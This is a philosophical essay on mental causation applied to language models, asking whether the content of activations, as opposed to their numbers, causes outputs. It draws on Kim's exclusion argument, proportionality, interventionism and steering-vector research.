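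## If the arithmetic explains the output, is there anything left for a belief to cause?

Prakash and colleagues predicted the answer "beer" from what their copied pointer represented, the first drink in the story. Someone could have reached the same answer by doing the model's arithmetic, without knowing that any of the numbers had to do with drinks. If the arithmetic is enough to produce "beer", it is hard to see what the pointer's content adds. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this kind of worry about the human mind into the exclusion argument.

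### Kim's argument

Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, introduces the idea with a scene from Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*. At dawn, twelve-year-old Douglas stands in his grandparents' cupola, pointing and giving orders. Lights come on, the courthouse clock booms and the sun rises, and Douglas thinks he made it all happen. In real life we would deny that he made the clock boom, because its machinery already guaranteed that it would. But physical events in Douglas's nerves and muscles also guarantee that his finger will move when he points. By the same reasoning, his decision to point seems irrelevant to the movement of his finger.

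Gozzano (2008), in *Levels, orders and the causal status of mental properties*, sets out Kim's premises. Slightly simplified, the argument is:

1. Mental properties supervene on physical ones, so anything with a mental property has some physical property that guarantees it.
2. Mental properties are not identical to physical properties.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
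4. No event has two sufficient causes, except in unusual cases of overdetermination, as when two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment.
5. So mental properties do not cause physical events.

The first premise extends the result to effects within the mind. Suppose Ana's belief that it will rain seems to cause her intention to take an umbrella. The intention depends on a brain state, and Kim thinks the belief could produce the intention only by producing that brain state. But the brain state already has a sufficient physical cause. We must therefore either identify mental properties with physical ones or accept, as *Review of Kim* puts it, that they have no causal influence on the physical world.

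Few philosophers want to avoid this choice by saying that all our behavior is overdetermined. Schiffer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found it hard to believe that "God is such a bad engineer". Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, objects to premise 4 on different grounds. The premise seems to depend on the idea that an effect takes a fixed amount of work, so that one sufficient cause leaves nothing for another to do. But if causes are whatever causal laws connect to effects, and there are laws about beliefs as well as laws about neurons, we can't add up the contributions of beliefs and neurons in this way.

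### The argument for a steered model

In the invented example, steering moved the activation for "Rome is in Brazil" to (4, 1), and the probability of the answer "true" rose to about 95 percent. Kim's argument then becomes:

1. Whether the model represents the statement as true depends on its numbers.
2. Representing the statement as true is not the same property as having those numbers, since a different model could do it with different numbers.
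3. The activations at one layer, together with the weights, are sufficient for the activations at the next layer, and so on up to the final probabilities.
4. Nothing produces those probabilities twice over.
5. So the model's representing the statement as true does not contribute to them.

The program may then pick a word partly by chance, but this doesn't affect the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a cause can count as sufficient if it determines the effect's probability.

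The third premise is much more secure for a model than for a person, because anyone with a copy of the model's weights can calculate each layer from the one before. Baker argues that if the premise conflicts with our ordinary explanations by belief, we should give up the premise and keep the explanations. That is a possible view about people, since nobody has traced every physical cause of a decision, but it is harder to hold about a model.

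### Identifying the belief with the numbers

The simplest reply is to deny premise 2. If representing a statement as true just is having a certain pattern of activations, then the two are a single cause, so they don't compete to explain the output.

The standard objection is that very different physical states can realize the same mental state. An octopus may feel pain although its nervous system is very different from ours. Likewise, the two LLaMA models' activations differ in size, so the models have no activations in common.

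Kim answers that there is no single property of pain, only pain-in-humans, pain-in-octopuses and so on, each identical to a different physical property. He imagines that researchers have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. They would have no reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains were wired differently. Marks and Tegmark's results give this answer some support, since the truth directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" agreed only in the larger model. A finding about "representing as true" in one model may therefore not hold in another.

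But things with different compositions can still share a single property. Block points out that diamond is a crystal and glass is not, and that they break differently. While they stay rigid, though, both obey the same laws of motion, and their rigidity seems to have the same effects. Experiments would have to show how similar models are in this respect. Kim's answer also means giving up Fodor's general law covering all models, because it gives each model its own property of representing as true.

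### The pigeon and the scarlet target

Yablo replies that the mental property is distinct from the physical one, but that the two don't compete as causes. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) describes his best-known example, a pigeon called Sophie who is trained to peck only at red targets. She pecks at a scarlet target. Its being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but nobody would conclude that its being red made no difference.

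Red seems to be a better candidate for the cause than scarlet. Yablo says that one possible cause *screens off* another if the effect would still have occurred with the first and without the second. Red screens off scarlet because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target. A cause should be proportional to its effect, which means it should include enough to bring about the effect and nothing unnecessary. More exactly, a cause must screen off anything more specific that contains it, and no part of the cause may screen it off. In this sense of "part", red is part of scarlet, and Socrates' drinking the hemlock is part of his guzzling it.

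The steered activation (4, 1) is too specific in the same way that scarlet is. In the example, the model favors "true" whenever the first number is larger than the second, so (5, 2) or (3, 1) would also have produced that answer. The proportional cause is therefore that the first number is larger. The exact numbers still matter for explaining why the probability was about 95 percent and not 80.

This reply supports treating coarse properties as causes, but a coarse property may still be purely geometrical, and it may not be the one that researchers have labeled "true". The probe from the same example classifies (4, 5) as true, with a score of 0.5, yet the model would favor "false" because 4 is less than 5. Proportionality then picks out the comparison between the two numbers as the cause, not the side of the probe's boundary on which the pair falls.

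Content is more plausibly a cause of behavior where no simple physical description covers all the cases. Yablo borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. Many different brain states could count as wanting this, and the only manageable way to group them is by what the cat wants. A model might be similar if it encoded truth along unrelated directions for geography, ethics and fiction, all of which led it to output "TRUE". Finding a single truth direction weakens this case for content, because geometry alone is then enough to group the states. Content would still be useful for grouping states across models that share no activation space.

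Critics doubt that the mind is related to the brain as red is to scarlet. Specific versions of one general property must exclude each other, as scarlet and crimson do, and *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that the mental and the physical don't meet this condition. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) also rejects the comparison after considering two common accounts of the mental. The comparison fits activations better. The list of activations at a given layer and position can't be both (4, 1) and (5, 2), so a region of activation space is related to its points much as red is to its shades, though this supports the comparison for regions more than for beliefs.

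It is also unclear how much proportionality shows about causes. The Brains Blog distinguishes Yablo's weaker claim, that "red" is a better account of what caused the peck than "scarlet", from his stronger claim that "scarlet" is false. The stronger claim is hard to accept, because saying that the scarlet color made Sophie peck adds unnecessary detail but doesn't seem untrue. If only the weaker claim is right, Kim can agree that the general property explains the peck better and still say that the specific one causes it. Even so, Sophie's case is a good counterexample to the idea that a sufficient cause always makes every other property irrelevant.

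### Explaining without producing

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit concede more to Kim. Suppose Fred coughs at a concert and annoys the conductor. Fred's cough produced the annoyance, but we can also explain it by saying that someone coughed, since a cough from Mary or Harry would have had the same effect. The fact that someone coughed ensures that there was a particular cough to annoy the conductor. Jackson and Pettit call this kind of explanation a program explanation. On their account, the fact that a model represents a statement as true could ensure that it has one of the activations that lead to "TRUE", and that activation would produce the answer.

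A content epiphenomenalist could accept all of this. Beebee (2017) reports in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists* that Jackson and Pettit once described a property of this type as "perfectly inert". They do call such properties causally relevant, but Beebee thinks they have shown only that the properties are useful in explanations. Bliss and Fernandez (2010) argue in *Program explanation and higher-order properties* that Jackson and Pettit's account works for higher-level properties but not for higher-order ones. In Kim's terminology, a higher-level property belongs to a larger thing, such as a whole animal instead of its cells, while a higher-order property is the property of having some other property that meets a condition. A belief is higher-order if having it means having some state or other that plays a certain role.

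Beebee expects some reply to Kim to succeed, probably one that treats causes as difference-makers, as interventionists propose. But she thinks that even then, functional properties would cause nothing. For example, a hallucinogen is any substance that tends to cause hallucinations. If a drug makes someone hallucinate, its chemistry explains why, and adding its being a hallucinogen as another cause would count the same cause twice. In another of her examples, a "letter-maker" is anything in a state that her presence at the computer typically helps to cause and that typically makes a letter appear on her screen. Her pet Fang becomes a letter-maker by standing on the "k" key. If he had not been a letter-maker, no "k" would have appeared, but his being one did not cause the "k" to appear.

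If "representing a statement as true" means only being in a state that tends to make a model answer "TRUE", then representing the statement as true can't cause that answer. Pettit replies that functional states, unlike simple dispositions, have to meet several conditions. For example, a state that counts as the belief that Chicago is in Canada should affect both the model's answers about currency and its advice about passports. Citing the belief to explain the answer "Canadian dollars" is informative because we can also use it to predict the passport advice. Beebee can agree that the explanation is informative, but she denies that this makes the property a cause, and she seems right to distinguish being informative from being a cause.

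She doesn't think this would be a disaster. Someone's pain would still be a physical event with effects, and we would still learn from "she said 'ouch' because she was in pain" that the person wasn't acting in a play. We could also go on influencing people through their beliefs. If Sally is getting ready too slowly because she is wrong about when her train leaves, we can show her the timetable, even though we can't adjust her brain directly. Researchers can adjust a language model's activations directly, but content still helps them find the right adjustment. Marks and Tegmark had to sort statements into true and false before they had a direction to add.

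Beebee's argument covers only properties that we define by their effects. Her objection would not apply to the informational kind of content that Fodor came to favor, but that kind of content depends on the system's surroundings.

### Exclusion threatens the numbers too

Kim's argument for excluding the belief as a cause also applies to the geometry of activation space. Two chips can store the same number in different patterns of electric charge, so having the activation (4, 1) depends on the charges in the hardware but is not identical to any one pattern of them. The charges are sufficient for the later charges, and eventually for the lit pixels that spell "true". The reasoning that excluded the belief therefore excludes the activation as a cause too. A direction is even further removed from the physics, because many different activations lie on its "true" side.

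Block makes the same objection for every science above basic physics. If causal powers always drain down to the level below, cells lose theirs to molecules and molecules lose theirs to particles. Physicists haven't ruled out that matter is infinitely divisible, and if it is, the argument seems to imply that nothing causes anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that it is therefore an open question whether cancer ever causes death. We should obviously reject the lawyer's argument, and Block thinks the premise to reject is premise 4.

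Kim replied that the draining stops at properties that a whole has because of how its parts are arranged. Being water, for example, just is being made of H₂O, so it keeps its causal powers. The mind is different, he thought, because the same person has both the mental property and the neural property underneath it, and these compete as causes. Gozzano objects that the nerve fibers fire, but the whole person feels the pain. If supervenience holds only between properties of the same object, as Kim says, the pain could change without any change in the firing of the fibers.

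Even if Kim's reply preserves water's causal powers, it doesn't obviously preserve those of activations. The same chip has both the charges and the activation, and storing the number 4 seems to mean having a charge that plays a certain role in the chip's circuits. By Kim's test, then, an activation is more like pain than water. Kim could still say that storing a 4 *on this chip* is identical to having a certain pattern of charge. But a defender of belief could then say that representing a statement as true *in this model* is identical to having an activation in a certain region.

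Beebee's worry generalizes in the same way. She quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who suggested that an event of being in pain is essentially a firing of neurons, unless "firing" and "neuron" also name whatever plays a certain role. In that case, we would have to look for something more physical. "Activation" also seems to name whatever plays a certain role.

Someone could accept all this and hold that only basic physics has effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that not everyone regards the causal powers of biological properties as sacrosanct. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help a content epiphenomenalist much, because that view depends on the soprano's pitch breaking the glass while her meaning has no effect on it. Pitch is also a higher-level property, since countless different movements of air molecules can produce the same note. If exclusion makes both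 pitch and meaning irrelevant, it can't distinguish them. Anyone who says that the numbers cause the output therefore needs a reply to Kim and has to explain why the same reply doesn't work for belief.

### What the hardware leaves open

There may be such an explanation. Once we decide how to read charges as numbers, the state of the hardware determines where an activation lies. It may not determine what the activation is about, since on an externalist view the Leeds and Dover models have the same activations but different contents.

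The replies to Kim work best when the lower-level property guarantees the higher-level one, as scarlet guarantees red. An activation doesn't guarantee a link to kettles, so representing kettles can't be identical to having an activation in some region, or contained in it. Yablo treats this as a second threat to mental causation, which comes from "within" the thinker instead of from "below". His own principle seems to make the threat worse, because the Leeds model would have printed "shelf 2" without any connection to kettles as long as its internal state had been the same, so that state seems to screen off the content.

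Yablo replies that his principle compares a cause only with its own parts. Some beliefs are "thick", meaning that if we take away the thinker's surroundings, what is left is an internal state that would have had the same effect. That state is part of the belief and screens it off. "Thin" beliefs contain no such part, so the principle doesn't count against them. To exclude thin beliefs, an opponent would have to require that a cause screen off every rival and that no rival screen it off.

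Yablo argues that hardly anything would pass this test. If each comparison is equally likely to go either way, he calculates a 56 percent chance that two candidates eliminate each other, an 82 percent chance that three do, and a 98 percent chance that five do. (The first figure should be 50 percent, because two candidates can't both win, but the others barely change.) Real candidates aren't random, so these numbers are only illustrative, but Yablo is right that the requirement is too strict.

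But thin beliefs don't explain a model's output very well. In the Leeds case, the thin belief would be that the kettles are on shelf 2, however the model encodes kettles. Another model with the same thin belief might have learned to call them K3 instead of A7, so it could fail to print "shelf 2" when someone asked it about A7. Yablo's principle doesn't rule out the thin belief, but to predict the output we would also need to know which code the model uses. Once we know the code and the shelf, we can predict the output without knowing that the code refers to kettles.

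Links to the world explain other effects better. In one of Yablo's examples, someone wins a game show because their beliefs about snack foods are mostly correct. A list of those beliefs would be too specific an explanation, because the person would also have won with different questions, or with different facts and beliefs that still matched. Similarly, a model might score well on a geography test because what it represents about cities matches where they are. But getting an answer right depends on the world as well as on the model. Marks and Tegmark measured the probability of the word "TRUE", which the model's numbers alone determine. Even if a reply to Kim shows that the activation's position helped cause that probability, the fact that the activation was about Chicago might have contributed nothing.

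## Does changing an output by intervention show that content caused it?

When Marks and Tegmark pushed a model's activations along a truth direction, its answers changed. In most fields, people find causes this way, by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the common-sense idea behind this method, that if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way should change E. Interventionism turns this idea into a theory of causation. The best-known version comes from the philosopher James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, and several philosophers have hoped to use interventionism to defend mental causation. Whether it shows that a steered state acts through its content depends on what counts as manipulating something in the right way.

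### Woodward's definitions

Woodward defines causes relative to a chosen set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable in the set stays fixed. Other causes act through chains of direct ones.

Much then depends on what an intervention is. Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, quotes Woodward's definition in full. Slightly simplified, I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

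1. I causes X.
2. When I takes certain values, X depends only on I and no longer on its other causes.
3. I affects Y only through X.
4. I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X.

Suppose doctors want to know whether a pill cures headaches, and they toss a coin to decide whether each patient gets it. If nobody can get the pill any other way, the coin alone determines who takes it. But if the patients who get the pill also lie down in a quiet room, the coin may affect their headaches through the rest instead of the pill. And if a nurse ignores the coin and gives the pill to patients who already seem to be recovering, a difference in recovery may not be due to the pill.

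Both definitions mention causes, so someone who had no idea what causation was couldn't learn it from them. Woodward accepts this because he wants only to show how causation and intervention are connected.

By these definitions, an activation's position along the truth direction can cause the model's answer. A researcher can intervene on the position by setting it to a fixed value, whatever it was before. The later layers then receive the new position, and the researcher's choice can affect the answer only through that position. Adding a vector doesn't quite count as an intervention, because the final position still depends on where the activation started.

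### Why content seems impossible to intervene on

The activation's content is a different matter. Suppose that content supervenes on activations, so that it can't change unless the numbers do. Baumgartner argues that Woodward's definitions then rule out content as a cause of anything the numbers cause. Applied to a steered model, his argument is:

1. The activation's position causes the answer.
2. Supervenience is not a causal relation, so the position doesn't act on the answer by first causing the content. Its route to the answer bypasses the content.
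3. An intervention on the content would therefore have to be independent of the position.
4. Nothing can change the content independently of the position.
5. So no intervention on the content is possible, and the content does not cause the answer.

The definition of a direct cause leads to the same result, because it requires changing the content while holding the position fixed. The conclusion resembles Kim's, but Baumgartner doesn't need Kim's premise that an effect rarely has two sufficient causes.

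Leaving the position out of our set of variables doesn't avoid the argument. Woodward defines a cause relative to a set of variables, but his definition of an intervention covers every cause of Y, including those outside the set. Otherwise, we would count some mere correlations as causes. Suppose the manager of a beach café orders more ice cream on hot days, when more people also swim and drown. If we considered only the orders, the ice cream sales and the drownings, the orders would count as interventions on sales. Because drownings would rise with sales, we would have to conclude that ice cream sales cause drownings.

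Baumgartner doesn't accept epiphenomenalism about mental states. He thinks scientists should settle whether mental states have physical effects. If a definition of causation settles that question in advance, he thinks something is wrong with either the definition or the assumption that mental properties supervene on physical ones without being identical to them.

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober think the argument holds the wrong things fixed. To find out whether X causes Y, they say, we should hold fixed anything that causes both, but not the physical state on which X supervenes. The belief can't change while the brain stays the same, so in their view, what would happen in that case has no bearing on whether the belief has effects. Baumgartner points out that this rule may be sensible but isn't the one in Woodward's book.

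### Woodward's amendment

Woodward later adopted a similar rule. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that exclusion arguments make mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, reconstructs the amended definitions, which make two exceptions:

- An intervention on X may also change whatever X supervenes on, and may affect Y through it.
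- When we test whether X causes Y, we hold the other variables fixed, except those that X or Y supervenes on or is linked to by definition.

One argument for these exceptions uses the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of low-density and high-density cholesterol. The first promotes heart disease and the second prevents it. If someone has 130 units of the first and 50 of the second, nobody can change the total of 180 while keeping both amounts the same, so a test of whether total cholesterol affects the heart can't sensibly require this. Similarly, a researcher testing whether a drug cures a disease doesn't try to give patients the drug while holding its chemistry fixed.

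Under the amended definitions, steering can show that content is a cause. If setting the activation's position changes both whether the model represents a statement as true and what it answers, then representing the statement as true causes the answer.

Baumgartner doubts that the comparisons support this. Total cholesterol is just the sum of the two amounts, so it can't have effects that compete with theirs. The drug researcher likewise assumes that the drug works through its chemistry, so only one process leads to recovery, however we describe it. But many defenders of mental causation say that a mental property is something further, with its own causal powers. When an effect might have two separate influences, we normally insist on holding one fixed while testing the other, and we may still need to do so here even though we can't.

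His second objection is stronger. It compares two theories of a decision that supervenes on a brain state. In one, both the decision and the brain state cause a signal to the muscles, while in the other, only the brain state does. Their predictions would differ only if someone changed the decision without changing the brain state, which is impossible. So no experiment can tell the theories apart, yet the amended definitions always count the decision as a cause.

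Baumgartner considers two ways of understanding this result. We could read the amended definitions as a claim that the second kind of structure never exists, but an epiphenomenalist would have no reason to accept definitions that build in this claim. Or we could read them as a convention for drawing causal diagrams, but then someone else could adopt the convention of drawing as few arrows as possible, under which the decision would never count as a cause.

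Woodward responds that if no possible manipulation distinguishes the two theories, they don't differ causally. That is a respectable view of causation, but it dissolves the dispute about content without showing that either side is right. The amended definitions also seem too permissive, so meeting them isn't strong evidence that content matters. For example, lifting Beebee's pet Fang off the "k" key would stop him from being a "letter-maker" and stop the letter from appearing, so his being a letter-maker would count as a cause of the letter.

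### When a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one

In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies use a stricter test that can favor the mental property over the physical one. On their account, a property F makes a difference to G if, in all relevantly similar situations, G is present whenever F is present and absent whenever F is absent.

They illustrate this with a drug that comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 milligrams and cures patients at 150 or more. If a patient takes 150 and recovers, taking at least 150 made the difference. Taking exactly 150 didn't, because a patient who took 200 would also have recovered. Nor did taking more than 50, because a patient who took 100 would still be ill.

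List and Menzies's main example comes from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech, which recorded from individual neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. From the neurons' average firing rates, a program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5 percent of the time, against 12.5 percent for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average, so a monkey can have the same intention with different sequences. If one sequence had been slightly different, the monkey would probably still have had the intention and made the same movement. List and Menzies conclude that the intention made the difference to the movement and the exact sequence did not. They call this downwards exclusion, because a higher-level cause rules out a lower-level one.

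In other cases, the physical cause excludes the mental one. Suppose a monkey made a very specific movement only when its neurons fired in one particular sequence, and other sequences realized the same intention without producing the movement. The sequence would then be the cause, and would exclude the intention. Both can be causes if the intention leads to the movement in all the most similar situations but wouldn't have done so with a different sequence behind it. So on this account, we have to look at how a particular system behaves to decide whether a physical cause excludes a mental one.

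Kim would object that real causation requires producing an effect, not just making a difference to it. List and Menzies reply that the idea of production is obscure, and that a cause must do more than guarantee its effect. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is guaranteed not to get pregnant, but the pill makes no difference to whether he does. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to their account and develops an alternative that casts doubt on their claim that difference-making refutes the exclusion principle.

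The monkey example has a problem when we apply it to content, because the average firing rate is a physical property that, like the intention, stays the same when the exact sequence varies. List and Menzies have a good argument that the intention is a better candidate for the cause than the exact sequence, but they haven't shown that it is a better candidate than the average rate.

### A model with three variables

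A small causal model shows how the same problem arises with steering. It has three variables:

- **Vehicle:** the activation's projection on the truth direction, which is how far it lies to one side of the boundary between true and false. A researcher sets this to +2 or −2.
- **Content:** whether the model represents the statement in front of it as true or as false.
- **Answer:** whether the model prints "TRUE" or "FALSE".

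Suppose that in this model a projection of +2 carries the content that the statement is true, and −2 that it is false. The model's answer depends on this content under the content hypothesis, but only on the projection under the vehicle hypothesis.

| | Content: true | Content: false |
|---|---|---|
| **Projection +2** | Steering produces this. Both hypotheses predict "TRUE". | Steering never produces this. Content hypothesis: "FALSE". Vehicle hypothesis: "TRUE". |
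| **Projection −2** | Steering never produces this. Content hypothesis: "TRUE". Vehicle hypothesis: "FALSE". | Steering produces this. Both hypotheses predict "FALSE". |

The hypotheses disagree only about the two combinations that steering never produces. Repeating the experiment doesn't help. To see why, suppose that the log odds of "TRUE" are

log odds = pV + qC

where V is the projection, C is 1 if the content is "true" and −1 if it is "false", and p and q measure how much each contributes. Suppose that steering from −2 to +2 raises the log odds from −2 to 2, or from a probability of about 12 percent to about 88 percent. Then 2p + q must equal 2. The vehicle could do everything (p = 1, q = 0), the content could do everything (p = 0, q = 2), or each could do half (p = 0.5, q = 1). All three fit perfectly, and they would still fit after a million more statements.

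List and Menzies's test can't distinguish the hypotheses either. Having a *positive* projection passes it, as the average firing rate did, because within this one network the projection is positive whenever the content is "true".

### Filling the empty cells

Researchers could separate the hypotheses by putting the same content in different vehicles. Suppose a researcher copies the network but changes the earlier layers so that they write −2 wherever the original wrote +2, and +2 wherever it wrote −2. The researcher also reverses the sign of every later weight that reads this number, so the copy gives the same answers as the original. Given "Paris is in France", the copy has a projection of −2, presumably represents the statement as true, and prints "TRUE". This result, which matches the bottom left of the table, counts against the vehicle hypothesis.

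A defender of the vehicle hypothesis will reply that the number and the weights that process it together explain the answer in both networks. That is a fair reply, but it gives up the idea that a place in activation space has any effect by itself. It also requires a different account for each network, and Fodor preferred laws about content to laws about syntax for much the same reason. The reversed copy is too contrived to show much, because the researcher built it to behave like the original. A more interesting test would use separately trained networks, or one network given the same statement in several languages. If the states that led to "TRUE" could be grouped by their content but not by any simple description of their numbers, List and Menzies's test would favor content over any of the particular vehicles.

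Researchers would also need a way to identify a state's content without looking at the answer, or content would predict the answer by definition. They could, for example, find out which statements and facts normally produce each state.

The other approach is to keep the vehicle and change the content. The twin warehouse models did this for kettles and toasters, and we can do the same for truth and falsehood. On an imaginary island, people use "is in" to mean "is not in" and "TRUE" to mean false. An islander who writes "Paris is in France. TRUE" means that it is false that Paris is not in France. If the islanders write only lines of this kind, their file could match one of ours character for character, and a network trained on it could have the same weights. After "Paris is in France", both networks have a projection of +2 and print "TRUE". But if content depends on how the people behind the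 text use their words, our network represents the statement as true and theirs represents it as false.

This is the combination in the top right of the table, and the vehicle hypothesis predicted it correctly. The content made no difference to which letters appeared, though a defender of content can point out that "TRUE" means false on the island, so each network's answer still expresses what that network represents. Someone who thinks content depends only on what is inside the network will say that the two networks represent the same thing, so the cell is still empty. On that view, content can never vary while the whole network stays the same.

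The second test therefore can't show that content causes the output, because varying content on its own either can't be done or doesn't change the printed word. Defenders of content have their best chance with the first test.

### Rescorla's argument

Michael Rescorla thinks interventionism can show that content matters without any test of this kind. He makes the argument in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012), where he also rejects the common picture of computation as the manipulation of formal symbols. He gives a shorter version in *Bayesian Models*, an interview with 3:16.

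Rescorla takes one of his examples of an interventionist explanation from the psychology of vision. According to one successful theory, the visual system starts by assuming that objects probably move slowly, which explains several motion illusions. If researchers weaken this assumption, the same objects look faster. The theory refers to what the visual system represents and correctly describes what happens when that changes, without describing any neurons. Rescorla thinks a good causal explanation needs no more than this.

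His argument about computation depends on where a system's contents come from. The symbols in an ordinary computer mean something only because people interpret them, so we can decide that a symbol stands for apples instead of pears and the computer will carry on as before. Their meaning therefore has no effect on the computation. But other systems help to generate their own contents, as people do through the way their thoughts work and their dealings with the world. For these, Rescorla argues roughly as follows:

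1. A property is causally relevant to an effect if intervening on the property is a way of changing the effect.
2. If someone manipulates a person into wanting orange juice instead of water, the person's mental representation must change too.
3. With a different representation, the person will behave differently, perhaps by going to the fridge instead of the tap.
4. So intervening on the content of a desire is sometimes a way of changing behavior, and content is causally relevant.

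A defender of formal syntax can accept that the person goes to the fridge but will deny that this shows content caused the behavior. In their view, the manipulation replaced one syntactic item with another, and the new item caused the trip through its syntax, not through being about orange juice. Woodward's original definitions support this objection, because the manipulation affects the behavior by a route that does not go through the content. Rescorla seems to need something like the exceptions in the amended definitions to count the manipulation as an intervention on content.

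He responds by denying that there is a separate syntactic item. He points out that the mathematical definition of a Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, requires it to operate on symbols but doesn't require that we be able to identify those symbols without mentioning what they represent. He proposes that many mental representations are "semantically permeated", which means that what they represent, such as water, is part of what makes them the representations they are. If so, replacing the representation of water changes more than syntax.

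This answer is more convincing when applied to people than to language models. We know the visual system's assumption about slow objects mainly through what it represents, but anyone can list an activation's numbers without knowing that they represent anything. Rescorla could reply that the numbers only realize the representation, as a sequence of neural firing realizes a monkey's intention. But then the representation supervenes on the numbers, and we again can't distinguish Baumgartner's two theories.

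It is also unclear whether a language model's contents are its own or come from outside. Rescorla takes digital computers as the standard example of systems whose contents come from outside, though he leaves open what to say about a very sophisticated robot. Unlike with a symbol in a spreadsheet, nobody assigned a meaning to the truth direction before training. But researchers chose to call it a *truth* direction, and renaming it a "likelihood direction" would not change any output, so the label has no effect. Whether the state has a content apart from the label, and whether changing that content would change the output, are separate questions.

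### Control and representation

Researchers who steer models face a similar gap between what they observe and what they say about it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examine the gap in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They use a classification by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which distinguishes three kinds of causal question. Applied to a model that refuses harmful requests, the questions are:

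| Kind of question | Example | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusal? | Researchers can predict refusal from the activations |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the conditions tested |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked on this occasion |

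A result of one kind doesn't justify a claim of a later kind. Joshi and colleagues think that counterfactual claims about models mostly can't be verified at present. This seems too pessimistic about claims that concern only activations, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice, once with a given change to the activations and once without. Their view is more reasonable for claims about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had represented the request as harmless. To verify such a claim, a researcher must first know which change in the activations would alter that representation and nothing else.

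If steering a model by adding αv to an activation changes its outputs, and the change varies with α, researchers can use the vector v to control the model. This doesn't establish that v corresponds to an internal variable that the model uses to compute its output, which is how Joshi and colleagues understand the common claims that a model represents honesty or has a "refusal variable". The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and adding v may change the outputs through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

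They compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not. Someone who looks at them, weighs them and picks them up will find no difference without a magnet. Similarly, an experiment on a model can at best narrow the explanations down to a group it can't distinguish between. Steering alone can't distinguish between the content and vehicle hypotheses.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how researchers describe their results. Of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The study inferred a claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so it shows more about researchers' wording than about any mistaken beliefs they hold.

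Control may be all that some researchers need, because they care only about whether a method works. But according to the paper, such methods often stop working when conditions change. Edits to a model's facts can fail when someone rephrases the question, and steering vectors can be too strong or too weak on unfamiliar inputs. Knowing what a vector corresponds to would help researchers predict these failures.

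To support the claim that a model represents a concept, Joshi and colleagues want evidence that the vector works across different kinds of text and has specific effects. Ideally, researchers would also have a causal abstraction, a simpler causal model whose variables they can match to parts of the network, so that interventions on both have corresponding effects. These demands are sensible, and few steering experiments meet them all. But a content epiphenomenalist could accept that a variable met every one. Joshi and colleagues define a feature geometrically, as a subspace, and treat its meaning as something that needs further evidence. Even if researchers proved that a model used such a variable to compute its answers, the variable could affect those answers because of its place in the computation, regardless of what it was about.

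## Is the effect due to the direction found, or would other pushes do the same?

Joshi and colleagues warned that a steering vector may be only one of many that work equally well. Marks and Tegmark had already found a possible example: a direction taken from text that states no facts had much the same effect as their truth directions. If many pushes change a model's answers in the same way, there seems to be no more reason to say that the one a researcher finds means "true" than to say it of the others. But different pushes may put a model into states with the same content, just as the same sentence can appear in many typefaces.

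### Different pushes with the same output

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs can't single out one steering vector. Their argument uses a matrix J, which records how much each output score changes when each number in an activation changes slightly. If a researcher adds αv to the activation, the scores change by approximately αJv. Suppose an activation has three numbers, the model has two scores, and the rows of J are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1). The first score then rises by 1 for each unit added to the first number and by 2 for each unit added to the third. With α = 1, three pushes have these effects:

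| Push | Vector | Change in first score | Change in second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| n | (−2, 1, 1) | −2 + 2 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| v + n | (−1, 1, 1) | −1 + 2 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Pushing by v and pushing by v + n have the same effect, even though the two vectors point in largely opposite directions (their cosine similarity is −1/√3, or about −0.58). As long as the approximation holds, adding any other multiple of n to v makes no difference either, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v.

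Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the layers respond smoothly to small pushes, that the prompts are varied, and that some pushes affect the output. They also need a vector like n to exist. One must exist in the example, because the activation has more numbers than there are scores. A real model has far more scores than numbers in an activation, so there may be no push that leaves every score exactly unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect many pushes to have almost no effect, which is plausible. But J also varies from prompt to prompt, and their proof treats n as having no effect on any prompt's scores. If another prompt changed the first row of J to (1, 1, 2), v would raise the first score by 1 and v + n would raise it by 2.

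Each of the equivalent pushes in the example is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) plus some multiple of n, and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) produces the whole effect by itself. So a researcher can't tell from the outputs how much of n to include, but can identify the part of the push that produces the effect.

### Adding random vectors

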